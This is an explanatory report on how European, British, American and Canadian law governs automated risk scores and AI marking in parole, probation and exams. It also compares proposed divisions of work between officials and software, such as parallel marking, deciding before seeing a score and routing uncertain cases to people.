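Under the ruling, a score's influence matters more than its official role. But a high rate of agreement doesn't prove that a score had much influence. Suppose a parole board refuses 90 of every 100 prisoners whom a tool rates high-risk, and would have refused 80 of them without the tool. The board agrees with the score in 90 of the 100 cases, but the score changed only ten decisions. The ruling doesn't settle which figure a court should use to decide whether the board "draws strongly" on the score. To estimate the second figure, a court would need a comparison with similar cases decided without a score, like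 the experiment with bail judges in Wisconsin, and few agencies have one.

The SCHUFA case was about the GDPR and a private contract. The Law Enforcement Directive uses similar wording, so a prisoner's lawyer could argue that the same reasoning applies to a risk score, but the court did not decide whether it does.

In February 2025 the court added a duty to explain. An Austrian woman had failed an automated credit check for a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The court held that people in her position are entitled to an explanation they can understand of how the system used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests. Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin man whose judge mentioned his COMPAS scores, had no such procedure available to him.

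Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, and making the contract exception easier to use. The proposal is part of a larger package on digital law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on the package. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations with the other EU institutions come next. The existing Article 22 remains in force until those negotiations end.

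### What the AI Act bans and what it delays

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates systems according to how much harm they could do. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, covers much of the work in dispute. In education, it includes software that decides who gets into a school or university, assesses what students have learned, chooses their level of education or watches for cheating in exams. In law enforcement, it includes tools that assess the risk of someone offending or reoffending. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines law enforcement to include "the execution of criminal penalties", which covers prisons and probation. A separate entry covers software that helps judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case.

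The Act also bans using an AI system to predict that a person will commit a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits. Profiling here means automatically processing personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, which describes every risk score. The ban therefore probably applies if the score is the whole assessment. If a probation officer also investigates the person and forms her own view, the tool is lawful but classed as high-risk.

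The Act makes an exception for tools that support a human assessment of whether somebody was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". A government could argue that a parole score qualifies because it rests on the prisoner's convictions, which are proven facts. But the score concerns a crime the prisoner might commit in the future.

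*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

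These duties address some of the reasons officials defer to software, such as poor training or a rule that makes overriding difficult. But an agency can meet them without showing that its overseers catch errors. Dutch probation officers were allowed to depart from OxRec, their risk tool, and still missed its swapped formulas. The Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as accuracy, testing and record-keeping, would have been more likely to expose that fault.

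None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. The duties for Annex III now start on 2 December 2027. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have since published one of the standards, on quality management. The ban on predicting crime from profiling alone has applied since February 2025, and the new regulation did not weaken it.

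Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, complains that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and that the EU has merely postponed the problem. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. People worried about faulty risk scores would object instead to the delay, which leaves prisoners without the protection for another 16 months. Protection from older tools may take longer, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make existing systems comply.

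### Is a probation score AI?

The AI Act applies only to AI systems, and it is unclear whether the most common risk tools qualify. The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system doesn't have to keep learning while in use.

The Dutch inspectorate applied this definition to the probation service's tools in its 2026 report. It classed OxRec as AI because software had used the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners to calculate how much weight to give each fact. It decided that three tools for assessing male sex offenders, STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, were not AI because people had devised their scoring rules.

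Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, find this distinction unconvincing. The three other tools also came from statistical research. The Act excludes systems that follow rules made only by people, but that exclusion seems meant for simple tasks such as filtering a customer database.

There is also a case for leaving OxRec out. It uses Cox regression, a method from the 1970s for estimating how long patients will survive. Researchers decide in advance which facts count and how they combine, and the calculation supplies only the weights. A neural network can also identify patterns they didn't specify, such as young people with many convictions forming a separate risk group. But whether people call a method statistics or AI depends partly on which department they work in. Bijlsma and colleagues point out that computer scientists apply the term machine learning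 to a standard spam-filtering method that also just estimates weights within a fixed structure.

In its guidelines, the European Commission takes a fairly broad view of what the AI Act covers, but the guidelines do not bind courts. If judges adopt that view, the Act could become a law about statistics in general and cover many ordinary formulas, including ones that predict which students will drop out. If judges take a narrow view, a score that can affect someone's liberty may fall outside the Act, even though the Act expressly lists such scores as high-risk. Bijlsma and colleagues leave the question open and expect the Court of Justice to decide it.

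A prisoner can lose as much from a table of points as from a neural network, so the method makes little difference to them. A tool that officers fill in on paper isn't "machine-based", so a prison service could take a formula outside the Act by having officers work it out on paper. The Law Enforcement Directive is better here because it applies to automated processing of any kind. It would cover a spreadsheet that added up Burgess's ones and zeros, provided that nobody made a decision after seeing the total.

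### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR's rule when it left the EU, then relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions came into force in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling determined the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

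The definition is close to the one European regulators already used. The bigger change is that an organisation no longer needs consent, a contract or a special law before it lets software make a significant decision. It must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. Similar rules apply to prisons and probation. A score based on age and convictions would therefore face fewer restrictions than one like OxRec, which also uses information about mental illness.

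This moves most of the protection from before the decision to after it. That works if the person finds out in time and someone reviews the case quickly. A pupil who misses a university place because of an automated decision in August needs an answer within days, and a prisoner may need help to write an objection.

### Who may mark an exam?

Ofqual, which regulates school exams in England, has stricter rules than data law. In September 2023 it told exam boards and other awarding organisations that AI may not be the sole marker of a student's work. Ofqual (2024) explained that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that AI marking might be biased, inaccurate or impossible to explain. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* traces the requirement for human judgement to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or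 the review of marking". Gateway, an awarding organisation, tells schools and colleges that the rule also covers work they mark themselves.

The first reason would still apply even if software marked better than any examiner, at least until Ofqual changed its definition. The second depends on evidence. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) relies on both. It says that AI is, for the moment, "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", which suggests that the answer could change. It also argues that students work for years expecting a trained person to mark their exams, and that they must be able to challenge a mark, which is difficult if nobody can explain it.

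The rule does not stop exam boards from automating simple marking. Ofqual does not count a computer as AI if it follows a marking scheme set by human experts and can't adapt beyond it. Ofqual's distinction resembles the Dutch inspectorate's, but it causes less trouble in marking because anyone can check a multiple-choice answer against the key.

Ofqual (2024) replaced its policy paper on 16 July 2026, after requests from three government ministers, and now puts more stress on innovation and growth. The sole-marker rule appears to still apply. BATOD, an association for teachers of deaf children, quotes Ofqual's assurance that its regulatory approach "remains the same" in its notice *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

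The industry would like to move faster. The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* points out that human markers are inconsistent too. It describes a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91 per cent of the time over tens of thousands of answers, and passed answers to people when its confidence was low. The association doesn't name the subject or explain what counted as agreement, so the figure is hard to judge. The same arrangement would break Ofqual's rule in an exam in England if nobody looked at the answers the software marked with high confidence.

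Ofqual similarly advises that detection software can supply evidence of malpractice but should not decide whether a student cheated, because it can flag innocent students and miss guilty ones, according to Digital Watch's *England’s Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications*.

### American and Canadian rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22. The leading case on sentencing is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin supreme court decided in 2016 and the US Supreme Court declined to review. Besides requiring independent reasons for a sentence, the Wisconsin court limited the use of COMPAS scores. A judge may not rely on a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge may consider it when deciding whether the offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it must not be the determining factor.

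That distinction is hard to apply. If a judge concludes from a score that a man can't live safely in the community, prison may be the only alternative. The court also required the report presenting the score to carry written warnings that the company keeps its method secret, that scores describe groups, that some studies have raised concerns about minority defendants, and that nobody had validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Knowing these weaknesses does not enable a judge to correct for them in the case before her.

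In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent more than 30 years in federal prison, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess his risk and psychology. He argued that nobody had shown that they worked for Indigenous people, a concern the service had known about since 2000. Canadian law requires the service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that its information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. A majority of the Supreme Court of Canada ruled that the service had breached this duty by using the tools without checking them.

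The court did not find that the tools were biased, and it rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. But under its approach, no one has to prove how much an official relied on a score, because a prison service has to check its tools even if every officer exercises independent judgement. A duty like this addresses what went wrong with OxRec better than a right to a human decision would, since the Dutch clients already had a human officer.

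Canada's federal government also has a Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019. Departments must assess a system's likely impact before using it and place it on one of four levels. Software may decide alone at the lower two levels, where effects are short-lived or easy to reverse, but a person must make the final decision at the upper two. The directive covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid it by calling a score advisory. Its main limits are that it is government policy rather than a statute, and that it doesn't cover provincial schools.

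Some American states have passed narrower laws. A 2025 Virginia law requires a human decision-maker in sentencing, probation and parole decisions, and lets defendants and prisoners challenge an AI tool's recommendation by the usual legal routes. A Montana law from the same year requires a responsible person to review AI recommendations that affect people's rights. Since 2019, Idaho has barred companies from using trade secrets to hide how pretrial risk tools work. A rule like Idaho's would have helped Loomis more than a requirement for a human decision-maker, since a human judge already decided his sentence. It also resembles the remedy in the Houston teachers' case, where the judge objected that the teachers could not check their scores.

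### Three cases under these laws

A parole bar like Louisiana's, a probation score that a judge reads before sentencing and an AI mark that a teacher signs would fare differently under European and British law:

| | Score bars a parole hearing | Score quoted to a judge | AI mark signed by a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data law | Needs a law and a right to human intervention | Judge decides, unless she draws strongly on the score | Depends on whether the teacher assessed the work |
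| EU AI Act, if the tool is AI | Probably banned now | High-risk duties from December 2027 | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| UK data law | Allowed with safeguards, stricter if it uses health data | Judge's involvement must be meaningful | Teacher's involvement must be meaningful |

The parole bar is the easiest to classify as automated, because nobody considers the prisoner's case before he loses his parole hearing. The laws differ in how firmly they prevent this. An EU member state can't override the AI Act with a national law, but a majority in the British Parliament could authorise a parole bar whatever its data law requires, and a majority of Virginia's legislators could repeal their rule.

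The judge's case is harder. She has heard the defendant and can reject the score, which is normally enough for her involvement to count as meaningful. But a probation officer may already have used the score in writing a recommendation. If the judge follows that recommendation without looking at the score, the score may still have influenced the sentence. A lawyer relying on the SCHUFA ruling would need to trace that influence, and reports seldom record what the officer thought before seeing the score. A defendant might do better to attack the score's accuracy, as Ewert did.

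When a teacher signs off an AI mark, EU and British data law treat the decision as hers if she has read the essay and can change the mark. If she only signs, the software has made the decision, and in a GCSE it has also become the sole marker, which Ofqual forbids. Data law may not apply to a homework exercise, because the mark has no significant effect on the pupil. At a university, signing without reading could also weaken the exemption for academic judgement.

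Ofqual's definition of an assessor includes someone who reviews marking, so a teacher may be able to check the software's marks instead of marking from scratch. It is harder to say how thorough her review must be. A school could record whether she entered her own mark before seeing the software's, which would be much better evidence of her review than a signature.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

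In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the law should give people a general right to a human decision. He argues that accuracy doesn't justify such a right where machines make fewer errors than people. People want to take part in decisions about themselves and to hear reasons, but a human process often allows little participation, and officials can't always give the real reasons for what they did. If the worry is bias or opacity, a state can regulate those directly. He suggests that people would be better served by a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", meaning one that meets proper standards of accuracy, fairness and procedure.

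His argument is persuasive for school places and for many marks. A family gains nothing if an official repeats by hand what the placement software does, and a pupil loses little if software marks their short answers correctly and no teacher reads them.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. This reason for having human judges doesn't depend on their accuracy. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle be tried herself, and knows what she is imposing, while software can't be in that position. A critic could answer that few judges or parole commissioners are ever likely to go to prison, and that many of them show little sign of imagining it. But the argument concerns what citizens owe each other when they punish, so a commissioner's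 lack of imagination is a reason to choose better commissioners.

Another, practical objection to Huq is that a prisoner can't tell whether his score is well calibrated, because calibration is measured across thousands of cases. A right to a good machine decision therefore requires a regulator with access to the software and the power to stop its use. Even then, if the score doesn't record a prisoner's circumstances, he needs a person who can hear about them and change the result.

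Huq rejects only a general right to a human decision, so his argument leaves room for a narrower one where liberty is at stake. Such a right would not replace the checks he wants. People made the decisions about Ewert throughout, but for 18 years after the concerns became known, they used tools that nobody had properly tested on people like him.

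## Which divisions of work between people and systems have been proposed?

A right to a human decision about liberty would leave open what software may do before or after that decision. Software can be limited to making favourable decisions, or it can mark students' work alongside a person, check people's decisions afterwards, or pick out the cases that need human attention. These arrangements address different faults, and some save no work.

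### Approving automatically, refusing by hand

Under one arrangement, software can grant a request but only a person can refuse one. Suppose 1,000 people apply to end their probation supervision early, and 600 clearly meet the written criteria. Software approves those 600, so officers read only the other 400 files, and every refusal is decided by an officer.

Someone who gets an early discharge by mistake won't complain, so the agency has to look for wrong approvals itself. Officers may also start to treat every file they get as a probable refusal, because they know the software has already approved the easy ones. The agency could reduce both problems by mixing 100 approved files, unlabelled, with the 400 that officers already read. If an officer wanted to refuse one of the approved files, a colleague could check whether the officer or the software was wrong.

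Letting software approve applications while people review the rejections works only if approving one person doesn't take a place from another. If a university has 200 places and lets software make 200 offers, it has in effect refused everyone else, even if a lecturer then reads every rejected application.

In another version, people review only the refusals that somebody contests. Joanna Williamson's working paper *Principles of AI use in marking* (Ofqual, January 2026) reports a continuing debate about whether human review should be the default or happen only on request. Review on request saves more time, but it favours people who know how to complain, and many prisoners don't. Neither version seems to have had a proper trial in schools or prisons.

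### Deciding before seeing the score

A probation officer could write down her own estimate before seeing the software's score, so that the score can't influence her first judgment. She would then decide whether to revise her estimate and give her reason. Green calls this approach promising and cites experiments in which it improved the decisions people made with software. But he doubts that better design can completely solve the problems of oversight.

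This takes longer than an unaided decision because the officer makes her own judgment and then compares it with the tool's. But it gives the agency a record of which decisions the score changed. Suppose the officer and the tool disagree in 250 of 1,000 cases, and she switches to the tool's answer in 100. If the tool turns out to be faulty, the agency knows which 100 cases to reopen first. The record can also expose an officer who writes "medium" for everybody and waits for the score.

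### Two marks for every script

Exam boards could have software mark every script and a person review every mark. Drawing on Williamson's paper, Ofqual warns that full review saves no work and that reviewers may not think the marks through. The paper adds that people may be worse at checking work than at doing it, especially when most of what they check is correct, and that the suggested mark may anchor their judgement.

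Parallel marking avoids the anchoring. An examiner and the software each mark the script without seeing the other's mark, and a second examiner reads it if the two marks are too far apart. Suppose a board has 1,000 scripts, pays £5 for each examiner's reading and 20p for each software mark, and finds any two marks too far apart on 10 per cent of scripts. That is close to the rate of disagreement in the project that the e-Assessment Association describes. The last row assumes that the software is unsure about 150 scripts.

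| | Human readings | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 1,000 | £5,000 |
| Two examiners, and a third if they disagree | 2,100 | £10,500 |
| Examiner and software in parallel, and a second examiner if they disagree | 1,100 | £5,700 |
| Software, with an examiner properly reviewing every mark | 1,000 | £5,200 |
| Software, with examiners marking the 150 scripts it is least sure about | 150 | £950 |

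Parallel marking costs 14 per cent more than using one examiner and 46 per cent less than using two. If the marks were too far apart on 30 per cent of scripts, as they might be for essays, it would take 1,300 readings and cost £6,700. In either case, it saves money only for an institution that already has two people mark everything. English exam boards don't, because they lack the time and money, and most marks stand unless they are selected for a quality check or someone requests a review. For these boards, parallel marking would cost somewhat more but improve the marking.

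The marks improve more when the software and the examiner make different mistakes. Suppose the examiner marks 80 of the 1,000 scripts wrongly, and the software gives the same wrong mark to 20 of them. The comparison picks out the other 60, plus 40 scripts that the examiner marked correctly and the software didn't. If the second examiner marks all 100 correctly, 20 wrong marks remain instead of 80. But if the answer key is wrong, the examiner and the software may both follow it, and nobody will notice.

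The board also has to decide what to do when the examiner and the software disagree. Some designs average the two marks. If an examiner gives an excellent essay 75 and the software gives it 67 because it bunches marks towards the middle, the average is 71, and the student loses four marks to a known fault in the software. Sending the essay to a second examiner avoids this. Williamson adds that a board should monitor whether disagreements affect some groups of students more than others, for example because of how they use language.

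A board could instead let software mark everything and have people re-mark a sample. This is cheap, but if a fault affects 10 scripts out of 1,000, a sample of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. If examiners find a bad mark that nobody can explain, the board may have to re-mark every script just before results day.

### Software that checks people's decisions

Software can also check decisions after people have made them and flag unusual ones. Ofqual regards checking the quality of human marking and training new markers as promising uses of AI. If an examiner's mark is far from the software's, the exam board can have someone else read the script or give the examiner more training. Recidiviz's *Dynamic Classification* tracks patterns in each prison's denials of programmes such as work release, so that managers can see where staff may be applying a policy inconsistently.

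Using automated scores only to check people's judgments addresses noise and prejudice while leaving every decision to people. The software can also be less accurate, because a false alarm usually leads only to a second look. Williamson reports a consensus among researchers that an automated mark needs less supporting evidence when it is used as a check than when it stands alone.

Officials may respond by avoiding whatever triggers the check. If software flags only the release of prisoners with high risk scores, parole commissioners can avoid awkward questions by refusing more people. A balanced system would also flag refusals of prisoners with low scores. A commissioner may have a good reason for an unusual decision, so someone should ask for the reason before changing anything. Exam boards already monitor their markers statistically, but parole commissioners, unlike markers, have no marking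 scheme to return to.

### Sending uncertain cases to people

An institution could let software handle the cases it is surest about and give people the rest. Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *Unequal Uncertainty*, study a related arrangement in which an official makes every decision but gets different information when a prediction is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by entropy:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

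where p is the predicted chance of, for example, reoffending. H is 1 when p is 50 per cent, and 0 when p is 0 or 100 per cent. If an agency counts a prediction as uncertain when H is at least 0.9, this covers everyone with a predicted risk between about 32 and 68 per cent.

This arrangement lets people spend their time on borderline cases, where equally accurate formulas often disagree. But a prediction may be uncertain because the model has seen too few similar people, in which case an officer with a full file may do better. Or it may be uncertain because about half of such people reoffend and nothing in the file shows which half. Sargeant and colleagues point out that the official knows no more about the future than the model does. The arrangement suits marking better, because an examiner can read the script and judge it.

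This division of work can also treat groups differently. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that appear less often in the data, so their members may wait longer for a decision and depend more on which official they get. Sargeant and colleagues compare hiding uncertain scores from the official with showing them under a yellow warning flag. They argue that both could lead to unlawful discrimination in Britain, but that the flag is easier to defend because the official still sees the prediction. Their legal analysis uses hypothetical cases, and they say it is unclear whether the flag improves decisions.

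Marking has a similar problem, because unless a question has one right answer, the scripts that go to examiners will in practice be judged by slightly different criteria from the rest. Predictions made with high confidence can also be wrong. A fault like the swapped formulas in OxRec, the Dutch probation tool, can make an uncertain case look clear, so an institution needs to check some of the confident predictions too.

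The £950 in the table leaves out the cost of showing that the software marks well. One group of researchers that Williamson cites found this work so slow and expensive that an off-the-shelf language model might save less than people hope. Over time, a board that needed only 150 readings would also train fewer examiners. Many examiners are teachers, so fewer teachers would take what they learn from marking back to their classrooms. The board would also have fewer people to call on if the software failed during the exam season.

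### Scores that can only bring help

A government could let officials use a score to offer someone a tutor, a drug course or advice, but forbid them from using it to punish or detain anyone. A false alarm would then do little harm, though a later legislature could lift the ban, just as Louisiana's legislature changed the purpose of TIGER.

Help can also be scarce, and then offering it to one person means denying it to another. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, show mathematically that serving people strictly in order of need can widen the relative gap between groups as places run short. Suppose 100 prisoners want a place on a course, 50 each from groups A and B. Forty of them have a high-need score, of whom 30 belong to A and 10 to B. Within each level of need, the prison chooses at random:

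| Chance of a place | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 places, high need first | 73% | 47% |
| 30 places, high need first | 45% | 15% |
| 30 places, two-thirds kept for high need and one-third for the rest | 37% | 23% |

With 60 places, members of A are about 1.6 times as likely to get one as members of B. If the prison cuts the course to 30 places and keeps the same scores and rule, they are three times as likely. Reserving ten of the 30 places for people with lower need keeps the ratio at 1.6. If the score measures need well, a prison could reasonably prefer the larger gap to giving those ten places to people who need the course less. Moon and Guha warn that such efficient allocation can still make people feel more unequally treated.

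Denying someone help can also have the effect of a sanction. Prisoners in Louisiana must complete courses before they can have a parole hearing, so those who do not get a place may stay in prison longer.

### Green's test for adopting a tool

All these arrangements assume that the institution should use a system. Green wants public agencies to prove this before they start, in two stages. In the first, the agency publishes a written justification. The agency must show that the use should not be banned outright, then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how far the tool can be trusted. Trust depends on open, rigorous tests of the tool on the actual task, and the standard rises with the harm an error could do.

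If a decision needs little discretion and the tool is trustworthy, Green proposes letting the tool do most or all of the work and warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, Green proposes that people decide without it. In mixed cases, people would decide by default and use the tool only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

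The agency also has to test the oversight it promises. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the tool, followed by continued monitoring. If the tests don't show that people can oversee the tool, the agency can't rely on their oversight to justify using it. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which is sensible given the evidence that oversight often fails.

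In the second stage, the public or an elected body approves or rejects the plan. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. Larger agencies could publish a proposal and respond to comments, as American federal agencies do when they make regulations.

The tests will be easiest to run on low-stakes decisions, where they matter least. Researchers can count how many wrong quiz marks a teacher catches, but a parole board first has to agree on what a better decision is. Approval by elected politicians also does little to protect unpopular people. Louisiana's legislators voted openly to make TIGER binding, so Green's second stage alone would not have stopped them. Only his first stage might have, because it includes bans and limits tools for decisions that need discretion.

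### A checklist for criminal justice

The Council on Criminal Justice's *Assessing AI for Criminal Justice* (2026) offers agencies a more detailed procedure. The council is a nonpartisan American organisation whose AI task force includes judges, police executives, technology developers and formerly incarcerated people. Agencies start by defining their problem and asking whether something other than AI would solve it better. They then check for prohibited uses, such as making decisions about liberty "without the possibility of substantial human review" or impairing a person's right to contest a decision. A system that fails this check can go ahead only if the agency removes the problem.

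Next, the agency rates the risk and the likely benefit. Risk is low only if the system has no direct effect on liberty or legal rights and its errors do little harm and are easy to correct. The scale is deliberately cautious, so a risk of 4 out of 10 could count as substantial. If the risk is substantial and the benefit low, the agency should generally avoid the system. If both are substantial, it can proceed with extra safeguards, including independent testing, a trial against current practice, a full reassessment every year and a way for people to challenge decisions.

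The framework also says agencies should not reuse data for a new purpose without a fresh assessment and approval. That would help prevent a score meant for offering support from being used to punish people. But the framework is voluntary, so it can't bind a legislature. Louisiana's parole bar would fail the check for prohibited uses, but the state's prison service would still have to apply it.

RAND's *An AI Taxonomy for Criminal Justice* (2026) criticizes how often people govern very different tools as a single category. The Council on Criminal Justice's framework partly shares this problem, since it classes anything that influences parole or directly affects access to programmes as a substantial risk. A waiting list for a welding course could therefore need the same safeguards as a parole score, although the council does tell users to adapt its advice to their circumstances. The council's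 *Critical Case Studies* (2026) applies the framework to three hypothetical uses, including tools for classifying prisoners. These cases illustrate the reasoning, but they can't show whether agencies that follow it make better choices.

### The case for no score

For some decisions, it may be best not to show the system's score to the person deciding. A parole commissioner who has read the whole file may learn little from a score calculated from the same file, but seeing it can anchor her judgment, make her more cautious and expose her to blame if she disagrees with it.

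Green adds that good oversight can entrench a tool that a government should not use at all, because the oversight weakens the critics' case. Before the European Commission drafted the AI Act, 62 civil society organisations asked it to set firm limits on several uses of AI, including risk assessment in criminal justice. They objected to the practice itself, so more accurate scores would not have satisfied them.

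Without a tool, officials lose information, and their unaided decisions can be noisy and prejudiced. Green replies that governments have other ways to constrain officials, and that rejecting a tool doesn't mean leaving everything as it was. A parole board could also keep scores out of its hearings and use them later to look for low-risk prisoners it keeps refusing to release. The scores would keep much of their value for finding inconsistent decisions, but some refusals would be corrected late.

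The Dutch probation service paused its use of OxRec. Researchers could compare officers' advice from before and after the pause began to learn what happens without a score, though the earlier advice drew on a faulty tool.

### Four decisions

The proposals differ partly because they treat different features of a decision as decisive:

| Proposal | Where it fits best |
|---|---|
| Automatic approval, human refusal | A wrong refusal is much worse than a wrong approval |
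| Person decides before seeing the score | The decision is serious enough to justify the extra time |
| Parallel marking | An expert can look at the same work again |
| Software checks people | There is time to correct a decision |
| People take uncertain cases | The case has an answer that a person can check |
| Scores only for help | A false alarm does little harm or is easy to reverse |
| Green's test | Discretion matters most, then trust in the tool, judged against the possible harm |
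| Council's framework | Liberty, legal rights, ease of correction and the chance to contest |
| No score | The decision is severe and has no checkable answer |

A weekly quiz, a final exam, a place on a prison course and a parole hearing have very different features:

| | Quiz | Final exam | Prison course | Parole hearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a mistake | Slight | Perhaps a lost university place | Perhaps a later release | Months or years in prison, or a new victim |
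| Reversible? | Yes | Until universities fill their places | If another place comes up soon | Lost time can't be returned |
| Checkable answer? | Usually | For short answers, much less for essays | For eligibility, not for who will benefit | No |
| Room for appeal | Ask the teacher | Ask for a review | Depends on the prison | Often a wait of years |

Software can mark a quiz, with the teacher checking any mark a pupil questions. A 2024 study that Williamson cites found that GPT-4 could already match expert markers on short answers, and suggested using such models where little is at stake. Having both the teacher and the software mark every answer would take more work than preventing the errors would justify.

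The final exam needs different arrangements for different types of question. Experts use their judgement on multiple-choice questions when they write the questions and the key, but on essays when they read the answers. A machine can apply the key, so a board could automate multiple-choice marking and use parallel marking or outlier checks for essays. It would need to settle disagreements before results day, because a corrected grade helps a student less once a university has filled its course. Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker would in any case keep examiners involved in marking the essays.

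If the prison has enough places on the course, software can admit everyone who meets the criteria and staff can review the refusals. If places are short, the prison has to choose between strict order of need and reserved shares. It also has to consider the consequences of a refusal, because a man who needs the course for his parole hearing has a much stronger claim to a human review than one who can take it next term.

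Automatic approval fits parole badly because a wrong release can hurt someone other than the person released. Sending only uncertain cases to people also fits badly, because the file contains no answer for them to find. Under the council's framework, the board could use an advisory score if all the framework's safeguards were in place. Green would allow one only if the tool were trustworthy and tests showed that it improved the board's decisions. Otherwise, the commissioners would decide without it.

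A parole board that is unsure whether to show its members a score could run an experiment. Some panels, chosen at random, would see the score after recording a provisional vote, and the others would never see it. The board could then count how often the score changed a vote and in which direction, and follow up the prisoners it released. It would still have to decide whether the changed votes were better.
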